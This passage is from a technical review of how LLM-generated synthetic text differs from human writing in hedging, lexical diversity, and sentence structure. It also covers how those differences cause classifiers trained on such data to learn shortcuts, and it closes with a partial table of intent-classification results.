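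Jiang and Hyland published counts for individual words, so other lists can be applied to their essays. Four of Shalevska's five hedges appear in those counts, with a combined rate of 5.9 per 1,000 words for the students and 3.2 for ChatGPT. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter list of 12 items, which leaves out "would", "often" and "about". That list gives roughly 7.3 for the students and 3.5 for ChatGPT. The students' rate drops from almost three times ChatGPT's to about twice, but it is still higher, so the choice of list cannot explain why the two essay studies disagree.

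**Genre** in the broad sense cannot explain the disagreement either, since both studies used essays, but it does affect how much people hedge. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to look for hedges in journal articles. In most fields nearly every article had some, but they were less common in a journal on fractals and one on electronics, perhaps because mathematical results need less qualification. A generator that hedged at one fixed rate would therefore hedge too little for some fields and too much for others.

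The rates per 1,000 words give a hint of this pattern:

| Study | Writing | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Meeting turns | 24.8 | 12.3 |
| Jiang and Hyland | Argumentative essays | 21.3 | 7.5 |
| Shalevska | Essays | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Pham | Research articles | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Human hedging rates differ by a factor of about 12 across the studies, and model rates by less than 4. The models hedged less than people where people hedged a lot, and more where people hedged little. Models may adjust their hedging to the occasion less than people do. But there are only four studies, with different lists and models, and an unusually high or low human count would produce the same pattern by chance.

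**The role given to the model** fits the results better. Jiang and Hyland told ChatGPT it was an expert in academic writing and asked for "a persuasive writing style", and Liu and colleagues told their models to convince someone. In both studies, the models hedged less than people. Pham asked for an article for a peer-reviewed journal, where caution is conventional, and Bakhshi told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably raised the number of genuine markers.

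The human persuaders and the students were also trying to persuade, so that goal cannot explain the gap. Models may instead exaggerate whatever manner the prompt calls for. Nobody in these studies tested this explanation by changing only the role. Khan and colleagues' facilitator, which had nobody to persuade, does not fit it well.

**The human comparison group** alone can change the answer. In Bakhshi's data, the models use fewer genuine markers than experts but more than non-experts. Jiang and Hyland's students were probably an extreme group. They used far more stance markers than published research articles do, which Jiang and Hyland attribute partly to the compressed form of the essay and perhaps to inexperience. ChatGPT's essays also had fewer markers than the research articles, so using the articles as the comparison would have narrowed the gap without reversing it.

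The model version may also matter. Shalevska used GPT-3.5, while Jiang and Hyland used GPT-4. The studies' prompts and human writers also differed, so the published counts cannot show which of these differences reversed the result.

### Counting hedges in a training set

A developer therefore cannot assume that synthetic text hedges too much or too little. To find out, the developer has to count hedges in text for the task itself, using the same list of hedging terms for the synthetic text and the human reference corpus. A generator asked for angry complaints and one asked for cautious medical questions may well err in opposite directions.

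The result also depends on whether hedges are counted per word or per message. Claude's chats in Liu and colleagues' study were almost five times as long as the human ones, at 70 words against 14. If people hedged 40 percent more often per word than Claude did, an average Claude chat still contained about 3.5 times as many hedges as a human one. A classifier that responds to a hedge anywhere in a message would find more hedges in the synthetic text, even though they are less frequent per word.

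A synthetic corpus can also contain as much hedging as a human one but with less variety in the hedging words. Shalevska's data come close to showing this. The average essay in both groups contained between 1.5 and 1.6 of the listed hedges, though the ChatGPT essays were shorter. Of ChatGPT's 159 hedges, 134 were "may", whereas people mainly used a mix of "may", "could" and "might". Two hedges drawn at random from ChatGPT's essays would be the same word 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the human essays.

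In Bakhshi's data, the models and the experts also have almost the same total of genuine and performed markers, at 0.356 per sentence for the models and 0.340 for the experts. But performed markers make up 32 percent of the models' total and only 17 percent of the experts'.

GPT-4 did not repeat the earlier model's reliance on "may". Among the hedges that Jiang and Hyland's essays share with Shalevska's list, "may" accounts for 41 percent in ChatGPT's writing and 43 percent in the students'. ChatGPT used a narrower range of rare hedges. It used 31 different hedges in all, and never "quite", "maybe" or "in my opinion", which the students used a combined 53 times. Some extra variety is expected from the students because they wrote three times as many hedges, but a random sample of their hedges as small as ChatGPT's total would still contain at least about 41 different forms. Crosthwaite (2026)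 cites another comparison by Jiang and Hyland, in which ChatGPT also used a narrower and more repetitive range of three-word phrases than British students did.

Among the common hedges, the students were slightly more repetitive than ChatGPT because they wrote "would" so often. Two hedges picked at random are the same 17 percent of the time in the students' essays and 14 percent of the time in ChatGPT's. A developer who looked only at the most common hedges would miss the loss of rare ones.

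None of these studies adjusted a synthetic corpus to match the human rate of hedging and then counted the kinds of hedge in it, and none examined training data for a classifier. The risk is clearest for a classifier meant to separate tentative statements from firm ones. If it learned to rely on "may" alone, it would recognise 84 percent of the listed hedges in Shalevska's ChatGPT essays but only 37 percent of those in the human essays.

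## Fluent wording and narrow vocabulary

An essay can lack rare hedges and still read well because lexical fluency is different from lexical diversity. Fluency means smooth, correct and conventional wording, while diversity is how many different words a text or corpus uses and how evenly it uses them. The customer message "card still not here, absolute shambles, been fobbed off twice" repeats no words but is not fluent. In the fluent message "I would like to check the status of my card. I would like to know when my card will arrive," six of the 20 words are repeats.

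### How length distorts the count

Linguists call each occurrence of a word in a text a token and each distinct word a type. The type-token ratio is the number of types divided by the number of tokens, so a text that never repeats a word scores 1. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) defines the hapax ratio as the share of types that occur exactly once.

Suppose one customer writes, "My card has not arrived." Another writes, "My card has not arrived. I ordered the card in May and the bank said the card was in the post."

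| Measure | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5 | 21 |
| Types | 5 | 15 |
| Type-token ratio | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Types that occur once | 5 | 12 |
| Hapax ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Moving-average type-token ratio (five-word window) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The second message contains three times as many different words as the first, but its type-token ratio is lower. Longer texts have to reuse words such as "the", so the ratio falls as a text grows, even if the writer's vocabulary stays the same. The hapax ratio falls here for the same reason.

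The last row of the table corrects for length using the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which averages the ratio over every run of a fixed number of words. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026), which compares vocabulary across texts of different lengths, recommends MATTR over a single ratio for the whole text. Even with a five-word window, most of the difference between the two messages disappears. Another length-corrected measure, MTLD, is the average number of words it takes for the ratio to fall to 0.72. According to *PSI-Bench* (2026), a paper on simulated patients with depression, MTLD is unstable for very short texts and more reliable above 100 words. It therefore suits essays better than customer messages.

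Text length can greatly distort type-token ratios. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compares texts that Gemini and GPT-4o Mini wrote in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. Over the whole experiment, Gemini produced 3,977 different Hausa words and GPT-4o Mini produced 13,895. Yet Gemini had the higher type-token ratios, 0.81 to 0.96 compared with 0.46 to 0.71, because its texts were very short.

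Text length can also distort comparisons between models and people. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi, most models used more distinct words than human authors but had lower type-token ratios. These models must have written more words in total, so their lower ratios may reflect length alone.

### Dense sentences and favourite words

Fluent machine-written text has a recognisable grammar. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They compared the continuations with what the human author had written next.

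Four of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models used present participial clauses, which add a second action with an "-ing" verb, at 2 to 5 times the human rate. They also used nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. A customer might write, "My card never came and now I can't pay." A version with both features would be, "The non-arrival of my card has caused considerable frustration, leaving me unable to pay."

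The other two models were base versions of Llama 3, without instruction tuning, and their rates were much closer to the human ones. Model size made little difference to style. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) found the same overuse of participial clauses and nominalisations in seven newer open models, in nearly every type of text they tested.

The instruction-tuned models also used some words far more often than people did. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words stand out in news reports or academic articles, though not in fiction. The models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, which matters when generating angry complaints.

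A word like "tapestry" makes a single text look rich in vocabulary. It looks repetitive only when it appears in every fourth text, so measuring diversity within individual texts will not reveal the problem.

### Varied essays that resemble one another

*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies. Nearly all of those that measured lexical diversity found less of it in text by models than in human text, and only two found more.

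Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found the opposite. ChatGPT's essays were more diverse than people's on all six of the study's measures. Two of these, the number of words and the number of different words, were higher partly because ChatGPT wrote more, but the other four do not depend on length. The human essays came from 240 people, who each wrote about whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge. Their education ranged from high school to a doctorate, and half were native speakers of English. Four versions of ChatGPT wrote 30 essays each on the same question.

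One of those four was MATTR with a 50-word window. The table shows it as the average number of different words per window, counting forms such as "learn" and "learned" as one word.

| Writers | Different words in 50 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People (range over eight groups) | 38.3–38.7 | 1.6–2.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.3 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 41.5 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 44.2 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT-o4 mini | 45.0 | 0.6 |

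The age of the models explains only part of the conflict with the survey. Of the 44 studies, 25 used GPT-3.5, and newer versions scored higher in Kendro and colleagues' data. But even ChatGPT-3.5 scored above every human group. The human writers may have scored unusually low because they received a flat fee, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. They also had only one essay question, which Kendro and colleagues suggest may not have given them much chance to show their vocabulary. This could be why education and native language made no difference to the human scores.

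The standard deviations matter more for training data. Each ChatGPT essay used a wider vocabulary than a typical human essay, but the essays from any one version differed much less from one another in vocabulary range than the human essays did. ChatGPT-4.5's average is about three human standard deviations above the human mean, so few people use as wide a vocabulary as it usually does.

Mixing the four versions would hide this. The combined ChatGPT essays have a standard deviation of about 1.7, close to the human figure of 1.9, but most of that spread comes from the gap between the two older versions and the two newer ones. The average is also still too high.

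Varied wording can also hide repeated content. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured variety in wording and in meaning separately. For story prompts, the wording score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a fully trained version, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's wording score may be low partly because base models tend to repeat themselves. Even so, a thousand generated complaints could use a wide vocabulary and still describe only a few situations.

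Repetition can also appear in phrases when it is hard to see in single words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how steeply frequency falls from common to rare words and phrases in human and machine-written text. The curves look very similar for single words but diverge for longer phrases, where the machine-written text relies more on its most common ones.

### Less varied sentence structure

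Homogeneity extends to sentence structure. Ju and colleagues had models rewrite the later parts of news and Wikipedia articles, then examined sentence structure as well as readability and sentence length. They also had models answer questions from an online forum where people explain things in simple terms. For all three kinds of text, they used software to turn each sentence into a parse tree, a diagram that divides the sentence into phrases within phrases.

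One measure of syntax was the depth of the parse tree. Two others counted the different kinds of phrase and of grammatical relation in a sentence. A fourth, the Yngve score, measures how far the tree branches to the left, as it does when a lot of material comes before the main verb. "That nobody answered my emails annoyed me" scores higher than "It annoyed me that nobody answered my emails". Both sentences are correct, but the first form is rarer in English.

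These four measures and readability, applied to three kinds of text, give 15 comparisons between human and Llama writing. Llama's spread was narrower in every comparison except tree depth in the forum answers. The human distribution had a long tail in 12 comparisons, and Llama's tail was shorter in nine of those. Llama's mean differed from the human mean in most comparisons, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

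The direction of the shifts gives some support to the idea that models exaggerate the style a prompt calls for. On readability and the Yngve score, Llama's Wikipedia articles were more complex than human ones and its forum answers were simpler, which Ju and colleagues describe as overshooting. But the forum answers were not simpler on any of the other three measures.

Llama-2 also tended to replace British spellings with American ones, which removes spelling variants. It also tended to add concluding sentences that real Wikipedia articles lack, which gives many texts the same ending.

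### Rewriting human text

Some developers have a generator paraphrase human examples instead of inventing new ones. This should preserve more of the human variety, because every text starts from a different person's writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that variety survives. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text".

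The researchers gave each text a complexity score, the average of five features including the type-token ratio, words that occur only once, and the distance between grammatically linked words. The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning, but they report that the variance of the score fell by 21 to 50 percent across datasets and models, which is an 11 to 29 percent drop in standard deviation.

The variance did not always fall. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, it rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, although a rise of that size could be due to chance. The type-token ratio also depends on text length, so where the variance fell, it could have fallen partly because the rewritten texts were more uniform in length.

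Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting removes information that classifiers use. They trained classifiers on human writing to predict the author's traits, such as age group or personality, and applied them to the rewritten texts. F1 fell by about 0.06 on average, and from 0.35 to 0.26 for age group. A developer who trains on rewritten text would face the reverse problem, because the training data would lack the wording that rewriting removes.

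Newer models also replace a writer's personal style with a more polished one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' own revisions of 86 essays with revisions of the same drafts by GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The essays were written in 2021 about self-driving cars, and each came with feedback from an expert. The models used fewer pronouns and more formal wording. One student's draft compared the technology to something from *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the draft, Gemini dropped the film and wrote of "a tangible reality".

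Abdulhai and colleagues then used a sentence encoder to compare each essay's meaning before and after revision. The students' revisions made small changes in many directions. The models made large changes in a similar direction, even when told to edit as little as possible, and moved the essays into a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays.

### A narrow vocabulary of insults

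Research on toxic language comes closer to testing whether a narrow vocabulary harms a model trained on synthetic text. Detoxification models learn to rewrite abusive sentences in neutral language without changing their meaning, using pairs of toxic and neutral sentences as training data. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025), Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko asked whether a language model could write the toxic sentence in each pair.

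They used five generators to write toxic versions of two kinds of text: neutral sentences from ParaDetox, an existing human dataset, and negative movie reviews. This produced ten synthetic training sets. They fine-tuned BART, a small language model, on each set and on the human data, then tested it on toxic sentences written by people. The joint score combines how well the output avoids toxicity, keeps the original meaning and reads fluently.

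| Training data | Distinct insults in training | Joint score | Distinct insults left after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 390 | 0.481 | 34 |
| Synthetic, from ParaDetox | 293–367 | 0.428–0.459 | 36–45 |
| Synthetic, from movie reviews | 326–386 | 0.322–0.362 | 40–49 |

The human data had the most distinct insults and gave the best results. Pletenev and colleagues conclude that the narrower vocabulary of the synthetic data is the root cause of the gap. However, the synthetic sets with more distinct insults did not always score higher. The set with the most, 386, led to a joint score of 0.338, while the set with the fewest, 293, led to 0.451.

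The source of the sentences mattered more. All five sets based on movie reviews did worse than all five based on ParaDetox, mainly because the resulting models were worse at preserving meaning. The human training data also came from the same dataset as the test sentences, which would have given the model trained on that data an advantage whatever the data's vocabulary.

Some insults also appear much more often than others in the synthetic data. One expletive appears 15,413 times in the set generated by Qwen3-32B and 2,678 times in the human data. The sets may differ in size, so proportions are a safer comparison. Among the five most common toxic words in each set, the top word accounts for 56 percent of uses in Qwen3-32B's data and 42 percent in the human data. The figure is 41 percent for the smaller Llama 3 8B, so not every generator relied so heavily on one word.

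The study trained a model to rewrite text, and its results may not carry over to classifiers. A classifier for toxic messages needs only to recognise an insult, which is easier than removing it while keeping the rest of the meaning. The classifier could still miss insults that are rare or absent in its training data.

### Where the narrowing comes from

The clearest example of a narrow vocabulary comes from fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one word from a list of 11. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent, "keeper" in 48.1 percent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 percent. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the stories as in a sample of 2,700 contemporary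 novels.

A model has less freedom to write about lighthouses when the prompt specifies a topic, but Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts. They also report that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

The public training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models, were searched for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the general web text but more common in the preference data, which consist of pairs of better and worse answers. At least one of the words appeared in 8.0 percent of the stories in the preference data, compared with 3.0 percent in the fine-tuning data and 10.9 percent in the data for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers.

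Preference data therefore probably contributed, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The fine-tuning data were much larger and contained more than two-thirds of the stories with these words. Even 10.9 percent is also far below 88.3 percent, so training must have amplified the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but did not test, that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content found in many of the other training stories, which would make a lighthouse keeper called Elias a safe alternative.

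Karouzos and colleagues found that when models lose variety depends on the training data. They followed two versions of Olmo 3 through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In the version trained to reason before answering, fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the base model's variety in meaning, and preference training removed only another 4 percent. In the version trained to answer directly, the losses were 38 and 23 percent. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent on average.

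The comparison is imperfect because the direct-answer version started from the fine-tuned reasoning version. But the fine-tuning data could plausibly explain the difference, since the reasoning version learned from examples written by only two other language models, while the direct-answer version used a wider range of sources. Some of a generator's lack of variety may therefore come from synthetic text in its own training data.

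## How classifiers over-regularise

A classifier over-regularises when it learns a tighter link between form and label than exists in human text. Form covers anything about how a text is written, such as an opening word, a polite phrase or a run of exclamation marks. The classifier that misread "kettle arrived broken" had learned to associate complaints with courtesy, because every complaint in its training data was courteous.

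Log-odds measure how strongly a form is linked to a label. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of texts with the label that have the form to the share of other texts that have it. A positive value counts in favour of the label, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the form carries no information about the label. A classifier over-regularises on a form if, with the rest of the text unchanged, it gives the form log-odds further from zero than those in human text.

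Over-regularising in this sense has little to do with regularisation, a training technique that penalises large weights so that a model depends less on any single feature. Too much regularisation makes a classifier ignore useful features, which is close to the opposite of relying on misleading ones. A moderate penalty might weaken a false link between a feature and a label a little, but it would also shrink the weights on words that do indicate the label.

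Over-regularisation also differs from overfitting to noise. A classifier that overfits has learned chance features of its training examples, such as a surname that happens to occur in three complaints. It does badly on new examples from the same source, and more data usually helps. An over-regularised classifier does well on new synthetic examples because the pattern it learned is a real feature of the generator's output. Training it on another 10,000 synthetic texts would only reinforce that pattern.

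In the study of child language, over-regularisation means applying a real rule of the language to an exception, as when a child says "goed" instead of "went". The child eventually gets it right because adults keep saying "went". A classifier trained on LLM-generated text also learns a rule that is too strong for human text in general, but its training data lacks the examples that could correct it.

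### One word, worked through

Suppose a developer trains a sarcasm classifier on equal numbers of sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts generated by an LLM. The LLM often begins the sarcastic texts with "Oh", as in "Oh great, another delay".

| Data | Sarcastic texts opening with "Oh" | Other texts opening with "Oh" | Log-odds with "Oh" | Log-odds without "Oh" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 60% | 2% | 3.40 | −0.90 |
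| Human | 6% | 3% | 0.69 | −0.03 |

In the synthetic data, "Oh" is 30 times as common in sarcastic texts as in others, but in human text it is only twice as common. If a person writes "Oh, it came today" with no other sign of sarcasm, a classifier trained on the synthetic data therefore gives the text a 97 percent chance of being sarcastic, when the correct figure is 67 percent.

That error affects few messages. If the two classes are equally common, only 4.5 percent of the human texts open with "Oh". The error in the last column affects the other 95.5 percent. In human text, the absence of an opening "Oh" is almost no help in detecting sarcasm. In the synthetic data, 40 percent of sarcastic texts lack it compared with 98 percent of other texts, so the classifier treats its absence as evidence against sarcasm.

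A sarcastic customer writes "Lovely, day nine and still no parcel". If these words are twice as likely in a sarcastic text as in any other, the correct odds of sarcasm are 2 × 0.94/0.97, or a 66 percent chance. The classifier calculates 2 × 0.40/0.98, or a 45 percent chance, and labels the message sincere. The other words would have to favour sarcasm by at least 2.45 to 1 to offset the missing "Oh", when 1.03 to 1 should be enough. These calculations treat "Oh" as independent of the other words, as naive Bayes does.

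*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) calls a link between a word and a label genuine if one would expect the word to help determine the label, all else being equal, and spurious otherwise. "Oh" is a real but weak sign of sarcasm, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group. A classifier can over-regularise on a genuine marker by giving it too much weight.

### When a marker gives away the label

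Over-regularisation starts from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does so much less reliably, or not at all, when the classifier is in use. The simplest shortcut is a marker that the generator uses mainly for one label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, looked for such markers in data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

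For an existing dataset, paid online workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions, then trained classifiers on the generated sentences without the captions. Without the caption, a classifier should have to guess which of the three kinds a sentence is, so its accuracy should be close to 33 percent. BERT reached 72 percent on the human sentences and between 86 and 96 percent on the generated ones.

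The human result was unsurprising, because *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) had already traced such patterns to how workers do the task. For example, to write a sentence that might be true, they often add a purpose to the caption.

GPT-4 often wrote contradictions by putting people in a swimming pool. "Swimming" appears 16,281 times in the 133,629 sentence pairs of training data it generated, and 92 percent of the sentences with that word are contradictions. In the human data, the most frequent word associated with contradictions is "sleeping", which appears 1,747 times, 84 percent of them in contradictions. The log-odds below assume that the three labels are equally common and that no sentence repeats the word.

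| Word | Share of contradictions | Share of other sentences | Log-odds with the word | Log-odds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Swimming" (GPT-4) | 34% | 1.5% | 3.14 | −0.40 |
| "Sleeping" (people) | 3.3% | 0.3% | 2.35 | −0.03 |

Both "sleeping" and "swimming" are strong evidence of a contradiction when they appear. As in the sarcasm example, the larger difference is in the last column. The absence of "swimming" is evidence against a contradiction, while the absence of "sleeping" makes almost no difference.

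Wrong labels cannot explain the shortcut in GPT-4's data, because Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94 percent of GPT-4's labels and 93 percent of the human ones in a sample of 300 pairs. With only ten words as features, naive Bayes exceeded 60 percent accuracy on each generated dataset but barely beat guessing on the human one.

Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones. Even BERT trained on human sentences did better on GPT-4's, classifying 88 percent of them correctly, compared with 72 percent of other human sentences. GPT-4 apparently used some of the same cues as people, but more consistently.

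The prompt caused part of the problem. Its example of a sentence that might be true contained the words "Someone" and "catch", and both became give-aways in Llama's data. The sampling settings, a temperature of 0.75 and a top-p of 0.9, also favoured common wordings. A developer could change both the prompt and the settings.

### Whether the classifier takes the shortcut

Classifiers that see only one of the two sentences have little to use besides the shortcut. Their accuracy shows that the shortcut exists, but a classifier that sees both sentences might not use it. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested classifiers that see both sentences on another shortcut in the same task. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first, but "The dog chased the cat" does not imply "The cat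 chased the dog".

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human examples to generate new ones. They also trained classifiers on between zero and 392,000 human examples, then trained each one further on either synthetic or human data. Full word overlap appeared in 3.9 percent of the synthetic pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, compared with 1.6 percent of the human ones. But it was also more common in the other synthetic pairs, so by their counts the log-odds rose only from 2.88 to 3.04, making overlap only slightly better evidence that the second sentence follows.

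Zhang and Pavlick expected synthetic data to improve accuracy on an ordinary test and reduce it on HANS, a test set designed to catch classifiers that rely on word overlap and similar cues. That happened only for the classifier that started with 20,000 human examples. The one that started with 392,000 also did worse on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, further training on human data helped HANS accuracy more, or harmed it less, than training on synthetic data.

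They also selected a deliberately biased synthetic set, in which pairs had full word overlap if and only if the second sentence followed from the first. Accuracy then fell towards zero on HANS pairs that had overlap but whose second sentence did not follow. Classifiers do use overlap as a shortcut when it is linked closely enough to the label, but this generator's ordinary output did not link them that closely. The generator had learned the task from hundreds of thousands of human examples, which probably kept its patterns close to human ones. A chat model working only from an instruction has no such examples to follow, and the swimming pools example suggests that its output can link features to labels much more closely.

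A more direct test is to change only the marker and see whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to automate this. A language model reads training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each with a true-or-false rule that a computer can check. Another model later edits texts so that researchers can verify which patterns affect the classifier. For the sarcasm classifier, the edit would delete "Oh" from texts that remain sarcastic without it. Lago and colleagues instead look for unusual synthetic data by examining how a classifier learns it during training.

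### When machine style gives away the label

A shortcut can also arise when no single word favours any label. If a developer generates texts for some classes and uses human texts for the rest, anything that distinguishes machine-written from human text also distinguishes those two groups of classes. The classifier can learn that a smooth, well-punctuated message belongs to a synthetic class. Once it is in use, all the messages come from people, so it will tend to miss messages that belong to that class.

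Developers can easily create this problem because they often need extra text only for rare classes. *The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (2025), for example, uses GPT-4o to write texts for under-represented categories. The method draws a new set of five real examples for each text, so that the results resemble the real ones without repeating one another. This should reduce the difference in style, but only the rare categories contain machine-written text.

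In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten classifiers to separate fake news from real news. People wrote all the real articles and half of the fake ones, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. On a dataset of celebrity news, the classifiers caught 98 to 100 percent of the machine-written fakes but only 56 to 78 percent of the human-written ones.

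To check whether machine-written fakes were simply less believable, Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase real news articles. The classifiers were much less likely to recognise the paraphrases as real than the human-written originals, so they had learned to treat machine style as a sign of fake news. Adding paraphrased real articles to the training data narrowed the gap, because machine style then appeared under both labels.

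Sources can differ in ways unrelated to style. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines a classifier that separates human from machine-written Russian text, trained on sources that each supplied only one of the two. Knowing a text's source was enough to tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly. Some of the human texts also contained repeated sentences, mostly because of how they had been collected, while none of the 1,079 machine texts did. Duplicating sentences in a text pushed the classifier towards calling it human. A developer who mixes sources may therefore need to match their formatting and cleaning as well as their style.

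The same problem occurs with images. *From Fake to Real* (2023) reports that adding synthetic pictures to fill gaps in a real dataset creates a new bias based on which pictures are synthetic. It proposes training on a balanced synthetic set and then fine-tuning on real pictures alone, so that neither stage mixes the two.

Adding synthetic text to only some classes does not always produce an obvious shortcut. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, sorted chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six classes, from harmless to extremist, and added machine-written paraphrases to the four rarest. When the paraphrases made up 5 percent of the training data, macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.623. At the other shares tested, from 2 to 15 percent, it fell to between 0.465 and 0.585.

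With 10 percent synthetic data, the classifier assigned 6.6 percent of test messages to the class for general offensive language, up from 4.9 percent with none. The correct share was 4.4 percent. A link between machine style and the rare classes should have lowered the share, by making the classifier less likely to put human messages in them. But extra examples of a class also make a classifier more likely to predict it, which may have hidden any effect of style. The scores are also fragile, because the test set contains only three extremist messages. Missing one of them would have lowered macro-F1 by about 0.03, more than the gain from synthetic data.

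### A test on travel requests

In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of shortcut on a task like the bank's. The researchers, from the University of Amsterdam and Booking.com, wanted to train an intent classifier without labelled human messages. For comparison, they used two human datasets, one from a company's trip-planning chatbot, with 11 intents, and one from a public collection of dialogues, from which they took 19 intents.

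GPT-4.1-mini wrote all the synthetic dialogues. Given the definition of an intent, it wrote one to five turns of conversation between a user and a chatbot. The prompt could also include a style attribute for the user's messages (such as formal, aggressive or bare keywords) and topic attributes (such as the destination or the number of travellers). For the main results, another model checked the intent of each user message, and the researchers discarded the messages that did not match. They then trained two small classifiers, DistilRoBERTa and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

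When trained on synthetic data, Llama reached 90.7 percent of the accuracy it had with human data on the company set (0.765 compared with 0.843) and about 93.3 percent on the public set (0.817 compared with 0.875). One passage in the paper swaps the two datasets, but its table and introduction both match the order given here. DistilRoBERTa reached about 86 percent on the company set and about 90 percent on the public set.

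Llama's macro-F1 on the company set was 0.788 with synthetic data and 0.728 with human data. More than half of the human training messages have the same intent, and four intents have fewer than 35 examples each. Extra examples of rare intents can raise macro-F1 even when overall accuracy falls. The synthetic training set was also about eight times as large as the human one.

#### Two synthetic classes among human ones

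Abbasiantaeb and colleagues compared two training sets. In one, every intent had synthetic examples. In the other, only two intents did, and the rest had the same number of human examples. The average F1 for those two intents was 0.84 with the fully synthetic set and 0.38 with the mixed one, although their training examples came from the same source in both. The researchers conclude that the classifier trained on the mixed set had used machine style to recognise the two intents.

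The paper does not identify the dataset, classifier or test data used for this comparison. Its other accuracy results come from human test messages, but its explanation of this one mentions training data that share "the same synthetic origin as test data", which suggests that the test data here were synthetic. A classifier that relied on machine style would have a lower F1 on either kind of test data, but for different reasons.

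If the test messages came from people, those with the two target intents would lack machine style, and the classifier would assign them to other intents, lowering recall. If all the test messages were synthetic, machine style would appear in every intent, and the classifier would lose precision by assigning too many messages to the two targets. The paper reports only F1, and an F1 of 0.38 could mean perfect precision with 23 percent recall, or the reverse.

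A drop in performance on human messages would mean that mixing human and synthetic classes breaks the classifier in use. If the drop were on synthetic messages, it would show that the classifier had learned the shortcut, but not how often human messages would trigger the same error.

Style may not be the only cause, either. Human and synthetic messages can also differ in length, in what customers ask about and in how they answer the chatbot's questions. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues say that more varied style prevents the collapse, but they do not report the mixed test with varied synthetic data, which would be a good check on their explanation.

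#### Style compared with topic

They did test variety when all the training data were synthetic. They generated 1,000 dialogues with style attributes, topic attributes, both or neither, and trained the two classifiers on each set. The table shows macro-F1 scores without filtering.

| Attributes in the prompt | Llama, company set | Llama, public set | DistilRoBERTa, company set | DistilRoBERTa, public set |
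|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.706 | 0.727 | 0.652 | 0.760 |
| Topic only | 0.743 | 0.736 | 0.624 | 0.734 |
| Style only | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.678 | 0.781 |
| Topic and style | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.752 |

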